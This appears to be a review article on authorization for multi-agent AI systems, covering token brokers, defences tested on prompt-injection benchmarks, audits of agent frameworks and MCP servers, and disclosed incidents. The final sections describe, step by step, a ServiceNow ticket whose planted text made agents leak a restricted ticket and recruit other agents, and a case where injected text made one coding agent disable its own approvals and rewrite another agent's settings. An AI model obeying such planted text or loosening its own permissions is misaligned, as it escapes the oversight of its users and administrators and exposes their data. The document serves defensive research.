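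For comparison, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a "default runtime", in which every sub-agent receives the same broad bearer token and the model decides which actions to allow. They ran one scripted attack for each of the four threats. All the attacks succeeded against the default runtime and failed against the broker.

They then attacked the broker's design in 11 ways, such as removing a restriction from a token, delegating a token that belongs to another agent, and using a token derived from a revoked one. The broker resisted all 11 attacks and rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens. The second result was expected, because nobody can guess a valid HMAC signature without the key, but the test is still useful for finding programming mistakes, such as a verifier that accepts a malformed token.

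As the researchers expected, one further attack worked, in which the thief presented the victim's SVID as well as the stolen token. The broker can't distinguish such a thief from the victim. An attacker with full control of the machine that runs Ana's reader could probably take both credentials, but the broker would still limit the attacker to the rights in the reader's token.

In 2,000 random scenarios, the broker reduced the blast radius of a compromised sub-agent to an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the default runtime. Most of this difference comes from the set-up, in which the default token covered every action in the simulated environment and the sub-tasks needed 1.5 actions on average. Doubling the size of the environment would double the ratio without any change to the broker. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's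 reach under the broker doesn't grow with the company. That is a real advantage of narrow tokens, but the hard part is working out exactly which actions each sub-task needs, and the simulation specified these in advance.

The researchers didn't test any live models, and they sell a related product. They haven't released the broker's code, so other people can't repeat the tests.

### When can a broker block a confused deputy?

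Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocks confused deputies, which they define as agents that use legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But a broker that allows every authorised action can't stop this, so their result holds only when the misuse falls outside the rights delegated for the task.

If Ana's mailer has a token for internal mail only, the broker can stop the mailer from sending the payroll file to an outsider, but not from sending a false payment request to her whole department. A token limited to one recipient would also block the department-wide request, but the mailer could still send that recipient false bank details.

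*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit applies to a whole class of defences. Its monitor checks which agent is acting, its purpose, the labels on the data, the operation, the destination, and whether anyone has revoked the delegation, but it does not examine the content. Suppose it lets an agent post comments on a public code review. It cannot distinguish a harmless comment from one containing a secret if everything it checks is the same, so it must allow both, and anyone reading the review gets the secret.

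The researchers also wrote 26 attacks, most of which used only rights the agents already had. Eighteen leaked secrets when there was no defence, compared with three under DelegateGuard, all through public review comments. A plain list of permitted destinations did equally well. In a further set of ten attacks, an agent either kept working after someone had cancelled its task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten, while DelegateGuard blocked them.

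A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret prevented every leak in the main test but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend checking content only where outsiders can see the destination. For Ana's company, that would mean filtering external mail but not the reader's queries to the invoice database.

### AIP's 600 attempts

Prakash tested AIP with six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. A program that checks a signature or an expiry time should give the same answer each time, so the result is closer to six successful tests than to 600.

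An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six attacks: using a tool outside the grant, replaying an expired token, signing with the wrong key and altering the token. It did not stop agents from delegating past the depth limit or delegating without giving a reason, which break rules that AIP added. Prakash's threat model excludes misuse of rights that an agent properly holds, so these tests don't cover Hardy's confused deputy problem.

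AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call that took 0.3 milliseconds without it. Prakash measured this on one computer, with no network delay between the agent and the tool.

### Assuming that the model obeys the attacker

A model may ignore injected instructions, so a low attack success rate can be due to the model's caution as much as to the defence. When testing APC, his system that narrows scopes and prohibits certain combinations, Muruaga assumed that the model always follows injected instructions, which isolated the effect of the defence.

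Muruaga first used InjecAgent, a public benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's output contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark supplies a record of the agent's earlier steps, and he checked whether APC would let the agent call the attacker's tool next. Every attack therefore succeeds without a defence.

| Condition | Data theft | Direct harm | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
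| APC with all its prohibited pairs | 0% | 60.4% | 29.2% |
| APC with one pair removed | 39.9% | 82.0% | 60.2% |

APC stopped all 544 attempted thefts because theft takes two steps, reading data and sending it out, and the company can prohibit that combination. Direct harm may take only one step. If an agent is allowed to make payments, a payment to the attacker is the same type of action as a payment to a supplier, and APC doesn't examine the details that distinguish them. About 308 of the 510 direct-harm attacks got through for this reason.

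The last row shows the cost of an incomplete list of prohibitions. Leaving out one pair allowed about 217 thefts.

Wrong labels can have the same effect as a missing pair. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, APC blocked 340 of 400 attack tools. The other 60 belonged to two types, including `DataExfiltrationTool`, which Muruaga's software had classified as writing data instead of sending it outside. With the correct label, the existing prohibition would have blocked them.

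### Inserting an attack into a live agent's work

AgentDojo is a more realistic benchmark, in which an agent works with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tools. It pairs ordinary user requests with attacks hidden in the data that the tools return. Muruaga let Claude Haiku 4.5 make its first legitimate tool call, then inserted the attacker's call as if the model had chosen it. The inserted call came from the benchmark's own solution to the attack. He ran each of the resulting 609 combinations of user task and attack with and without APC.

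| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the type of tools | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without APC, for example because the agent had not yet read the data that the attacker wanted.

With APC, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For instance, if the user's request required the agent to write to the calendar, APC could not distinguish that entry from the attacker's. The other four attacks deleted files after reading them, a combination that Muruaga had not prohibited.

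Inserting the call makes the result largely independent of the model's caution, so it should remain informative as models change. But the attacker can use only one type of attack, at a fixed moment, and can't try something else after a refusal. Muruaga also designed 23 attacks with full knowledge of APC, and says no outside team has attacked it.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) applies a similar principle inside an operating system. It puts the agent in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and gives the compartment access only to the functions the task needs. During AgentDojo's attacks, the model tried 2,095 calls to functions outside its compartment's rights, and the kernel refused them all. To simulate an attacker in full control of the agent, the researchers also replaced it with a script. As with the broker, the refusals show that the limits work, but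 not that the permitted calls are harmless.

Neither InjecAgent nor AgentDojo requires one agent to delegate to another. Muruaga tested delegation separately, in 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers. APC gave the expected answer in all of them, including 76 where the expected answer was a refusal. This is good evidence that the program follows APC's rules, but weaker evidence about how a group of live agents would behave under them.

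### SEAgent's stricter rule on outside text

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on the same two benchmarks with models that could ignore the attacker. On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent and none against the agent with SEAgent. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on InjecAgent either, including those that aimed at direct harm.

SEAgent did better than APC on direct harm because of one broad rule. Once an agent has received unverified text from outside, it can't use any tool labelled moderately or highly sensitive that changes something or runs a command. Muruaga reports that a simulated version of SEAgent let 59.2% of direct-harm attacks through, but his simulation omitted this rule and only stopped sensitive data from leaving. His result is therefore weak evidence of how SEAgent performs against direct harm, although it seems to contradict Ji and colleagues.

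That rule could also stop Ana's request. A supplier's invoice is text from outside, and sending mail changes something. If an administrator labelled the mail tool as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would refuse to send the summary. Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on another benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and 5.13% of those that used three or more. It blocked only two tasks in all, and in both the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. A company that handles many documents from outside could have a much higher rate of false alarms.

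SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so it isn't a default-deny system. Its perfect scores apply to attacks that its four rules cover, and it would allow any other attack.

There is less evidence on systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues tested the confused deputy problem on a single case, their attack on the smart lock. SEAgent blocked it because the search agent was labelled "unfiltered", meaning that nobody had verified it. In a larger test with five or nine agents, they measured speed and task success but did not enforce any policies, because a language model was simulating the tools. The test therefore can't show how many legitimate handovers the rules would block.

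### Progent lets a model write the policy

Someone has to write APC's prohibitions and SEAgent's rules in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model writes the first version before it reads any outside text. Progent then blocks every tool call that the policy doesn't allow.

The agent may later need more access, so the model can propose policy changes as results arrive. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one refused. If so, someone must approve the change; otherwise, Progent applies it automatically. Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the model to propose letting Ana's agents send external mail. The solver would detect the extra permission regardless of the model's stated reason, and Ana could refuse it.

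With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically approved every proposed policy extension to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every extension, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were extensions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

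Most of the protection came from the first policy. When it was left unchanged, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. This is encouraging because the model writes that policy from the user's request alone, before an attacker can influence it.

Shi and colleagues also tested a group of agents, made up of a coordinator and six specialists in jobs such as banking, email and travel. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, it applied one policy to the whole group because all the agents worked for the same user. The result supports default deny in multi-agent systems, but the experiment didn't test narrowing permissions at each handover. If the agents handling Ana's request shared one policy, a hijacked reader could send internal mail itself.

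### AgentCap checks where an argument came from

AgentCap also aims to stop direct harm. Besides issuing narrow tokens, it records the source of sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. If the recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap blocks the call, even when the agent has the right to make payments. It allows the payment if the user also named the recipient.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on all 949 AgentDojo attacks and all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks. The last column shows the drop in task success, in percentage points, when there was no attack.

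| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 |

Some of the remaining attacks required only that the agent write a certain answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments not marked as sensitive, or arrived through a field not marked as untrusted. The zeros for GPT-5.4 are promising, but Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

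In small scripted tests of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or use them in an unrelated session. This shows that the software applies its own delegation rules. Muruaga's 99 scenarios show much the same for APC.

### Two comparisons with Progent

Muruaga and Suresh and Gao each compared their own system with Progent on AgentDojo and reached different conclusions about how much work Progent lets an agent finish.

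Muruaga used handwritten Progent policies. No attack succeeded against either Progent or APC. Under attack, Progent's agent completed 88.5% of tasks with office tools and 59.7% with banking tools, while APC's completed 86.7% and 58.8%. The weighted difference was 1.6 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set for treating the systems as equivalent.

Suresh and Gao had GPT-4o write Progent's policies. Under attack, Progent's agent completed 59.64% of tasks, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap's. The policies often allowed only the values GPT-4o had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap, which implies that around 5% of attacks succeeded, well above the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported. The two teams used different versions of Progent and may have used different versions of the benchmark, so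 the reason for the gap is unclear.

Who wrote the policies probably explains much of the disagreement about task completion. Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies themselves after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, though they finalised them before running the tests. Their comparison is therefore partly between handwritten and generated policies. A company can't read all its employees' future requests before it writes a policy, so handwritten policies may do worse in practice than on a benchmark.

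### What each test counts as a successful attack

In all these studies, the people who built a defence also tested it. The definition of a successful attack differed between studies, so a score of zero doesn't mean the same thing for every system.

| Defence and testers | How the attack reaches the defence | An attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, Dantuluri and Sundi | A script makes the request | The broker allows a forbidden action |
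| AIP, Prakash | A script presents a bad token or delegation | AIP accepts it |
| DelegateGuard's 26 attacks, Tran-Truong and colleagues | A script makes the request | A secret reaches somewhere the attacker can see |
| APC on InjecAgent, Muruaga | The test assumes that the model obeys | APC allows the attacker's tool |
| APC on AgentDojo, Muruaga | Software inserts the attacker's call | The benchmark finds that the attacker's goal was met |
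| SEAgent, Ji and colleagues | A model reads planted text and may ignore it | The agent carries out the attack |
| Progent, Shi and colleagues | A model reads planted text and may ignore it | The agent carries out the attack |
| AgentCap, Suresh and Gao | A model reads planted text and may ignore it | The attacker's action takes place |

The scripted tests are best at finding errors in the enforcement software. They can't show whether a model would have attempted the attack or whether the agent could still do its job. Tests with live models can show both, but their results depend on the model and the wording of the attack.

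*aiAuthZ* tested its gateway with two current models on 20 combinations of banking task and attack from AgentDojo. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so the gateway could not lower the success rate. It did block seven calls that the models made for the attacker, which shows that the models were not completely immune. GPT-5.4's 33.23% in Suresh and Gao's much larger test is another reason not to rely on the model alone.

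### The cost in speed and finished tasks

The checks themselves take very little time.

| Defence | Time for one check |
|---|---|
| DelegateGuard | 1–2 microseconds |
| Dantuluri and Sundi's broker | About 2.6 microseconds |
| APC | 49 microseconds (median) |
| AgentCap | 80 microseconds to verify a token (median) |
| SEAgent | 3,000–6,000 microseconds (average) |

Even SEAgent's six milliseconds are negligible beside a language model call, which often takes a second or more. Most of these figures exclude network delays, which would matter more if the check ran on another machine. Progent also needs extra model calls to write and update its policies, and those calls must take far longer than any check in the table.

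A more serious drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all 949 AgentDojo combinations three times. When APC refused every action that needed human approval, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer user tasks than without APC. Simulating a person who gave approval reduced the loss to 8.6 points. The loss was largest in banking, at 18.8 points under the strict setting, while travel tasks showed no loss with simulated approval. Because Muruaga used a different model for the inserted attacks, no single run measured both APC's protection and the full reduction in completed tasks.

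In the *aiAuthZ* test, a strict list of permitted payments reduced task success from 100% to 80% on both models when there was no attack, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The sample is small, but the problem is common, because such a list can't distinguish a new supplier from a thief when the company has never paid either before.

Employees who lose one task in ten will probably ask for wider permissions, and an administrator may grant them without much thought. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' main benchmark, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks when the initial grant was carefully limited. After they added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded, although the monitor was working as before.

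## Audits of frameworks, live servers and organisations

The broker, APC and the other experimental defences protect only the companies that install them. Most developers start from existing software, and Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much protection it offers before anyone adds to it. They turned their four threats into eight requirements for a system of agents:

- Provenance: cryptographic evidence links every agent's authority to a person's grant.
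- Narrowing: a delegation can reduce rights but never add any.
- Sender-constrained credentials: a stolen credential doesn't work for the thief.
- Short lifetimes: credentials expire soon after issue.
- Rotation: keys and secrets change automatically.
- Revocation: news of a withdrawal reaches the enforcement points promptly.
- Audit: a tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a delegation chain.
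- Enforcement outside the model: the model never decides what it may do.

They consider the last requirement the most important.

### Three frameworks and MCP

Dantuluri and Sundi compared these requirements with the default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, and with the authorization rules that MCP published in July 2026.

| Subject | How they examined it | Requirements met by default |
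|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it | None |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that executes tools | None |
| MCP authorization | Read the specification | One fully, five partly |

For LangGraph, the researchers built a real workflow but replaced the model with a script that made the attacker's tool calls, and the calls went through. Inspecting code provides weaker evidence than running it, since a check could be somewhere they didn't look, but a built-in authorization system would be hard to miss.

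None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so the result is a warning to developers rather than a list of bugs. If Ana's company built her agents in LangGraph and connected the reader to the mail tool, nothing in LangGraph would stop a hijacked reader from sending mail, though a gateway or the mail server could still block the message. The audit covers only what comes with the frameworks, so it can't show how many companies add their own checks.

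### MCP's authorization rules

MCP's higher score is based on servers using its authorization rules, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. It says that servers running on the user's own machine should take credentials from the local environment instead.

A remote server that does use the rules refuses a client without a token and directs it to an authorization server. Ana logs in through her browser and approves the request, and the client then attaches its new token to every call. The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. If the invoice server needs data from the payroll system, it has to get a separate token.

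Several of Dantuluri and Sundi's marks for MCP look generous. They give it partial credit for sender-constrained credentials because a token works at only one server. But the tokens are bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one at that server. The only requirement they say MCP meets in full is short token lifetimes, yet MCP's rules recommend, rather than require, that authorization servers issue short-lived tokens.

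They give MCP no credit for narrowing, and its rules for requesting extra rights widen access instead. If a call needs a right that the token lacks, the server should reply with the name of the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with its old scopes plus the new one. If hidden text led Ana's reader to call a payment tool, the server's refusal could prompt the client to ask for permission to approve payments, and Ana's answer on the approval page might be the only obstacle. The procedure has no step that removes a scope once the task is finished.

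A client may also start with more permissions than it needs. When the server's first refusal doesn't list the necessary scopes, the client should request every scope the server advertises. Servers are supposed to advertise only the scopes needed for basic use, so how much the client requests depends on how carefully the server's developers chose them.

In May 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced six changes to authorization for the July revision. For example, clients must check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies one, and must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reviewed all six and found no fundamentally new authorization concepts. The changes make it harder to trick a client into trusting the wrong server, but they don't narrow rights when one agent delegates to another.

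### Nine standards against eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi also judged what nine standards and token formats could provide. These include OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth.

| Standard | Fully provides | Partly provides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Short lifetimes | Provenance, revocation, audit |
| OAuth 2.1 | Short lifetimes, enforcement outside the model | Provenance, narrowing, revocation, audit |
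| OAuth token exchange | Provenance, short lifetimes | Narrowing, audit |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Sender-constrained credentials, short lifetimes, rotation | Provenance, revocation |
| OAuth tokens bound by mutual TLS | Sender-constrained credentials | None |
| DPoP | Sender-constrained credentials | None |
| Macaroons | Provenance, narrowing, enforcement outside the model | Sender-constrained credentials, short lifetimes, revocation |
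| Biscuit | Provenance, narrowing, enforcement outside the model | Sender-constrained credentials, short lifetimes, revocation, audit |
| MCP authorization | Short lifetimes | Provenance, sender-constrained credentials, audit, enforcement outside the model |

None of the nine standards meets all eight requirements. Even a company that combined them all would only partly cover revocation and audit, and only SPIFFE provides rotation.

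The researchers based the marks on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite readers to challenge individual cells. The MCP row is an obvious candidate because it contradicts their framework audit. In that audit, MCP partly provided rotation and revocation by default but did not provide audit, whereas in this table rotation and revocation are outside its scope and audit is partly provided. The framework audit concerned defaults and the table concerns what a standard can do, but this doesn't explain the conflict over rotation and revocation, because MCP can't provide them by default if they are outside its scope.

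The marks for enforcement outside the model are also doubtful. Dantuluri and Sundi write that none of the nine standards requires it, yet they give full marks to OAuth 2.1, macaroons and Biscuit. Services check these tokens without consulting the model. But a company could issue one token covering all of Ana's rights and let the model decide which to use, so partial credit seems fairer.

Macaroons and Biscuit probably don't deserve full marks for provenance either, because neither by itself identifies the agent that added a restriction. Token exchange gets full marks for provenance and short lifetimes, although its standard guarantees neither. SPIFFE's full mark for sender-constrained credentials is correct for certificates but not for JWT-SVIDs, which are bearer tokens.

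Nearly all these corrections would lower a mark, so they strengthen the conclusion that a company has to combine several standards. They also make the table less useful for choosing which standards to combine.

### An independent audit of tool calls

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), an independent researcher, examined in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* whether agent frameworks check that the values in a model's tool call are permitted. He read specific versions of the public code of LangChain and LangGraph (treated as one framework), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three can limit which tools an agent may use, but none checks the values in a tool call against a policy by default.

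LangChain finds the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. An account number in the correct format passes even if it belongs to a thief. Developers can require human approval for calls, but this isn't on by default. LlamaIndex confirms that a tool with the requested name exists, then runs it.

Developers using Stripe's toolkit can restrict the available actions and the API key's permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

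He confirmed the LangChain result by running the framework with a simulated payment system. A script standing in for a hijacked model sent a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. A similar demonstration worked in LlamaIndex. His own control, ScopeGate, blocked the call in LangChain because the account was not on the operator's approved list.

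ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared test. That test had exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which accepted `NaN` ("not a number") as a payment amount. The prototype checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, which is always false for `NaN`, so it allowed the payment. Requiring the amount to be an ordinary number between zero and the limit fixed the problem.

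The two audits overlap only on LangGraph, where both report, using different methods, that the framework leaves authorization to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi regard this as corroboration, and they are right about that basic finding, but the agreement doesn't cover delegation because Mellafe Zuvic studied single agents. Both audits also promote a control that fills the gap they describe, but anyone can check the central claim because the frameworks' code is public.

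Mellafe Zuvic also summarises a companion test of 27 models, which measured how often they attempted an unauthorised action when an attacker presented it as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, with large differences within each group. He used his own attack texts and grouped the models himself, so the exact gap means little. But a company that saves money by running sub-agents on cheap models has particular reason not to rely on the framework's defaults.

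### 7,973 live MCP servers

Operators may do better or worse than the specification requires. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index connected machines. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers examined 100 of the servers that replied by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

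| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server without authentication lets anyone who can reach it call its tools. This is not always a mistake, since some servers may offer only public information. The researchers checked a random selection, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. In one case, however, a company had put its internal customer database online without a login, so anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

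The 40.55% is a share of network addresses, not of services or users. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates only when both the address and the port matched, so a service running on ten machines could count ten times. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they discarded 387 as redundant. The scan also misses servers on private networks, where a company would normally keep something like Ana's invoice database.

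The security company Knostic scanned about 2,000 MCP servers in 2025, but the results are now mainly of historical interest because the protocol's authorization rules have since changed.

### Why all 119 OAuth servers failed

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. They did not choose these servers, about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan, at random. They started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a new client register itself automatically. Apart from the redundant servers, they excluded 573 that they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers were probably the least likely to be in the sample. They also excluded 32 that turned out to require no authentication, which are presumably among the worst protected.

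In a normal login, after Ana approves a client, the authorization server sends her browser to the client's return address with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for a token. With a safeguard called PKCE, the client also creates a secret at the start of the login and must present it with the code, so a stolen code is useless on its own.

| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone may register a client with any return address | 114 |
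| The server accepts logins with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client that nobody registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the MCP login but not the login to a connected service | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a return address embedded in another login | 7 |
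| A code works more than once | 6 |
| A value that should prevent forged logins is missing or predictable | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws in total, although these counts add up to 335. They confirmed the flaws by hand, using their own accounts, and stopped before accessing anyone's data.

The most common flaw is little more than open registration, which every server in the sample had by design, but it can still cause serious harm. An attacker registers a client with their own return address, then sends Ana a link to the genuine login page. If she approves, the server sends the authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can use the server with Ana's rights. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and holds the secret. A sender-constrained token wouldn't prevent it either, because the server would bind the token to the attacker's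 key.

The attack works only if Ana follows the link and approves the request, so a critic could reasonably call open registration a risk rather than a flaw. The broader result would still largely hold, because at least 102 of the 119 servers either accepted logins with weak or missing PKCE or hid the return address from the user. The work also led to nine entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

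MCP's July rules deprecate dynamic registration, although servers may keep it for compatibility. In the preferred method, a client's identifier is the web address of a file that lists its return addresses. An attacker can also publish such a file, so the authorization server needs to check that it trusts the website hosting it, but the rules make that check optional. The rules also require clients to use PKCE, but an attacker who writes the login link can leave it out unless the server requires it.

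Of the 119 servers, 81 also connected to another service on the user's behalf. For example, an MCP server for a note-taking app might log in to the app. A token stolen from one of these 81 servers could give the attacker access to the user's account on the other service. Tools with narrow rights would limit the damage, even though the attack doesn't involve a language model.

### What organisations report

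Scans can't reach inside companies, so the evidence about internal practice comes mostly from asking people. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. In January 2026, 228 IT and security professionals responded online (Cloud Security Alliance, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*, 2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

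Respondents could give more than one answer about which identity an agent uses when it acts:

| Identity | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Shared accounts and human identities are the worrying answers, because an agent gets all the rights of the account or identity it uses. The answers overlap, and a company with one agent on a shared account counts the same as a company with hundreds, so they don't show what proportion of agents work this way.

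Credentials may also last a long time. Only 20% of respondents said their agents' credentials changed continuously or with every use. Another 17% said daily or weekly, 21% said monthly or less often, 9% said rarely or never, and 33% did not know.

The survey is weaker evidence about excessive rights. Some 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but 53% agreed only "somewhat", and nobody compared the agents' rights with their tasks. The press release's headline also overstates one result. It gives 68% as the share who can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, but in Baron's report that is the share who could not do so "very clearly". Meanwhile, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to whoever or whatever had started them.

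Other figures are inconsistent. The press release says 85% of organisations use agents in production, but 18% of respondents said they used no agents, which leaves at most 82%. Some respondents may have answered questions about agents their company didn't have. Because the survey had only 228 responses and a sponsor that benefits from alarming results, it supports the claim that shared and borrowed identities are common but is weak evidence of exactly how common they are.

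Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources, excluding vendors' marketing, and concluded that few documented deployments reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. Companies publish little about their internal controls, so the better systems may be undocumented.

None of this evidence includes a figure for how many agents use SPIFFE. The survey's 52% for application or workload identities is at best a loose upper limit on the share of organisations that use SPIFFE for agents, because the category would probably also include cloud provider roles and OAuth client IDs. Zhou and colleagues sorted servers by how clients log in, not by whether the programs behind them have SVIDs. Block's use of SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth shows that a large company can run the combination in production, but not how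 common this is.

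## Disclosed vulnerabilities and incidents

An audit can find a missing check without establishing what an attacker could do with it. Security researchers have shown what attackers could do in several commercial products, usually by attacking their own test installations and reporting the result to the supplier. In the largest case, at OpenAI in July 2026, agents broke into another company's systems with no outside attacker involved.

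### ServiceNow agents that recruit each other

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests, and Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, found that a user with almost no permissions could get these agents to carry out tasks for them.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. The ticket agent reads and categorizes support tickets, and the records agent can read, create and update many kinds of record. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and filed a ticket from that account. In the ticket's description, he instructed any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do this itself.

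When the administrator had the ticket agent process this ticket, the software found the records agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its text into the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

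Much of the power in this case came from the administrator, although AppOmni describes it as a harmless agent recruiting more powerful ones. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, so both agents already had the administrator's rights. The ticket agent lacked only the tools to use them, and the records agent had those tools. Limiting each agent's tools therefore gave little protection as long as one agent could call on another.

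Red Hat's rule limits an agent to the rights it shares with its user. This user was an administrator, so the rule would have helped only if the records agent's own rights were narrow. David C passes on a stricter rule that fits the case better, which reduces an agent's rights to those of the person whose text it is reading. Under that rule, neither agent could have opened the restricted ticket, because the person who wrote the malicious ticket couldn't open it.

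Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models that ServiceNow offered supported agent discovery, the software grouped agents in the same channel into one team, and it made each newly published agent discoverable to its teammates. ServiceNow told Costello that all this was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the recruitment "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

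The fix is therefore up to each customer. Costello recommends a separate team for each task, so that an agent reading tickets can't reach one that changes records. For tools that change records or send email, he also recommends supervised mode, in which a person approves each action. Separate teams seem more dependable, since an administrator who approves dozens of routine updates a day may not read the next one closely. AppOmni (2025) announced a product for monitoring Now Assist agents that November, so it had a commercial interest in the finding, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour.

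### One coding agent rewrites another's settings

Rights can also leak between agents that never exchange a message. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, gives an example involving Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, coding agents that a developer may well use on the same project. Willison (2025) summarised it on 24 September 2025.

Coding agents keep their settings in ordinary files, which determine which commands an agent may run without asking and which MCP servers it starts. Rehberger used text planted in a project to make Copilot edit its own settings and turn off approvals. Some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission before an agent could change its own settings, but Copilot could still write to other files, including Claude Code's settings.

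In one attack, planted text leads Copilot to add a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next uses Claude Code, it loads the changed file and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then loosen Copilot's settings. The attack needs only Copilot's ordinary permission to write files and Claude Code's permission to start the programs listed in its settings.

Rehberger reported the attack to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Its security team decided that the problem wasn't severe enough to need an immediate fix, though it might improve the protections later. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, March 2026) describes the same technique, which Kaplan had found before he came across Rehberger's post. He reported that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting their own settings.

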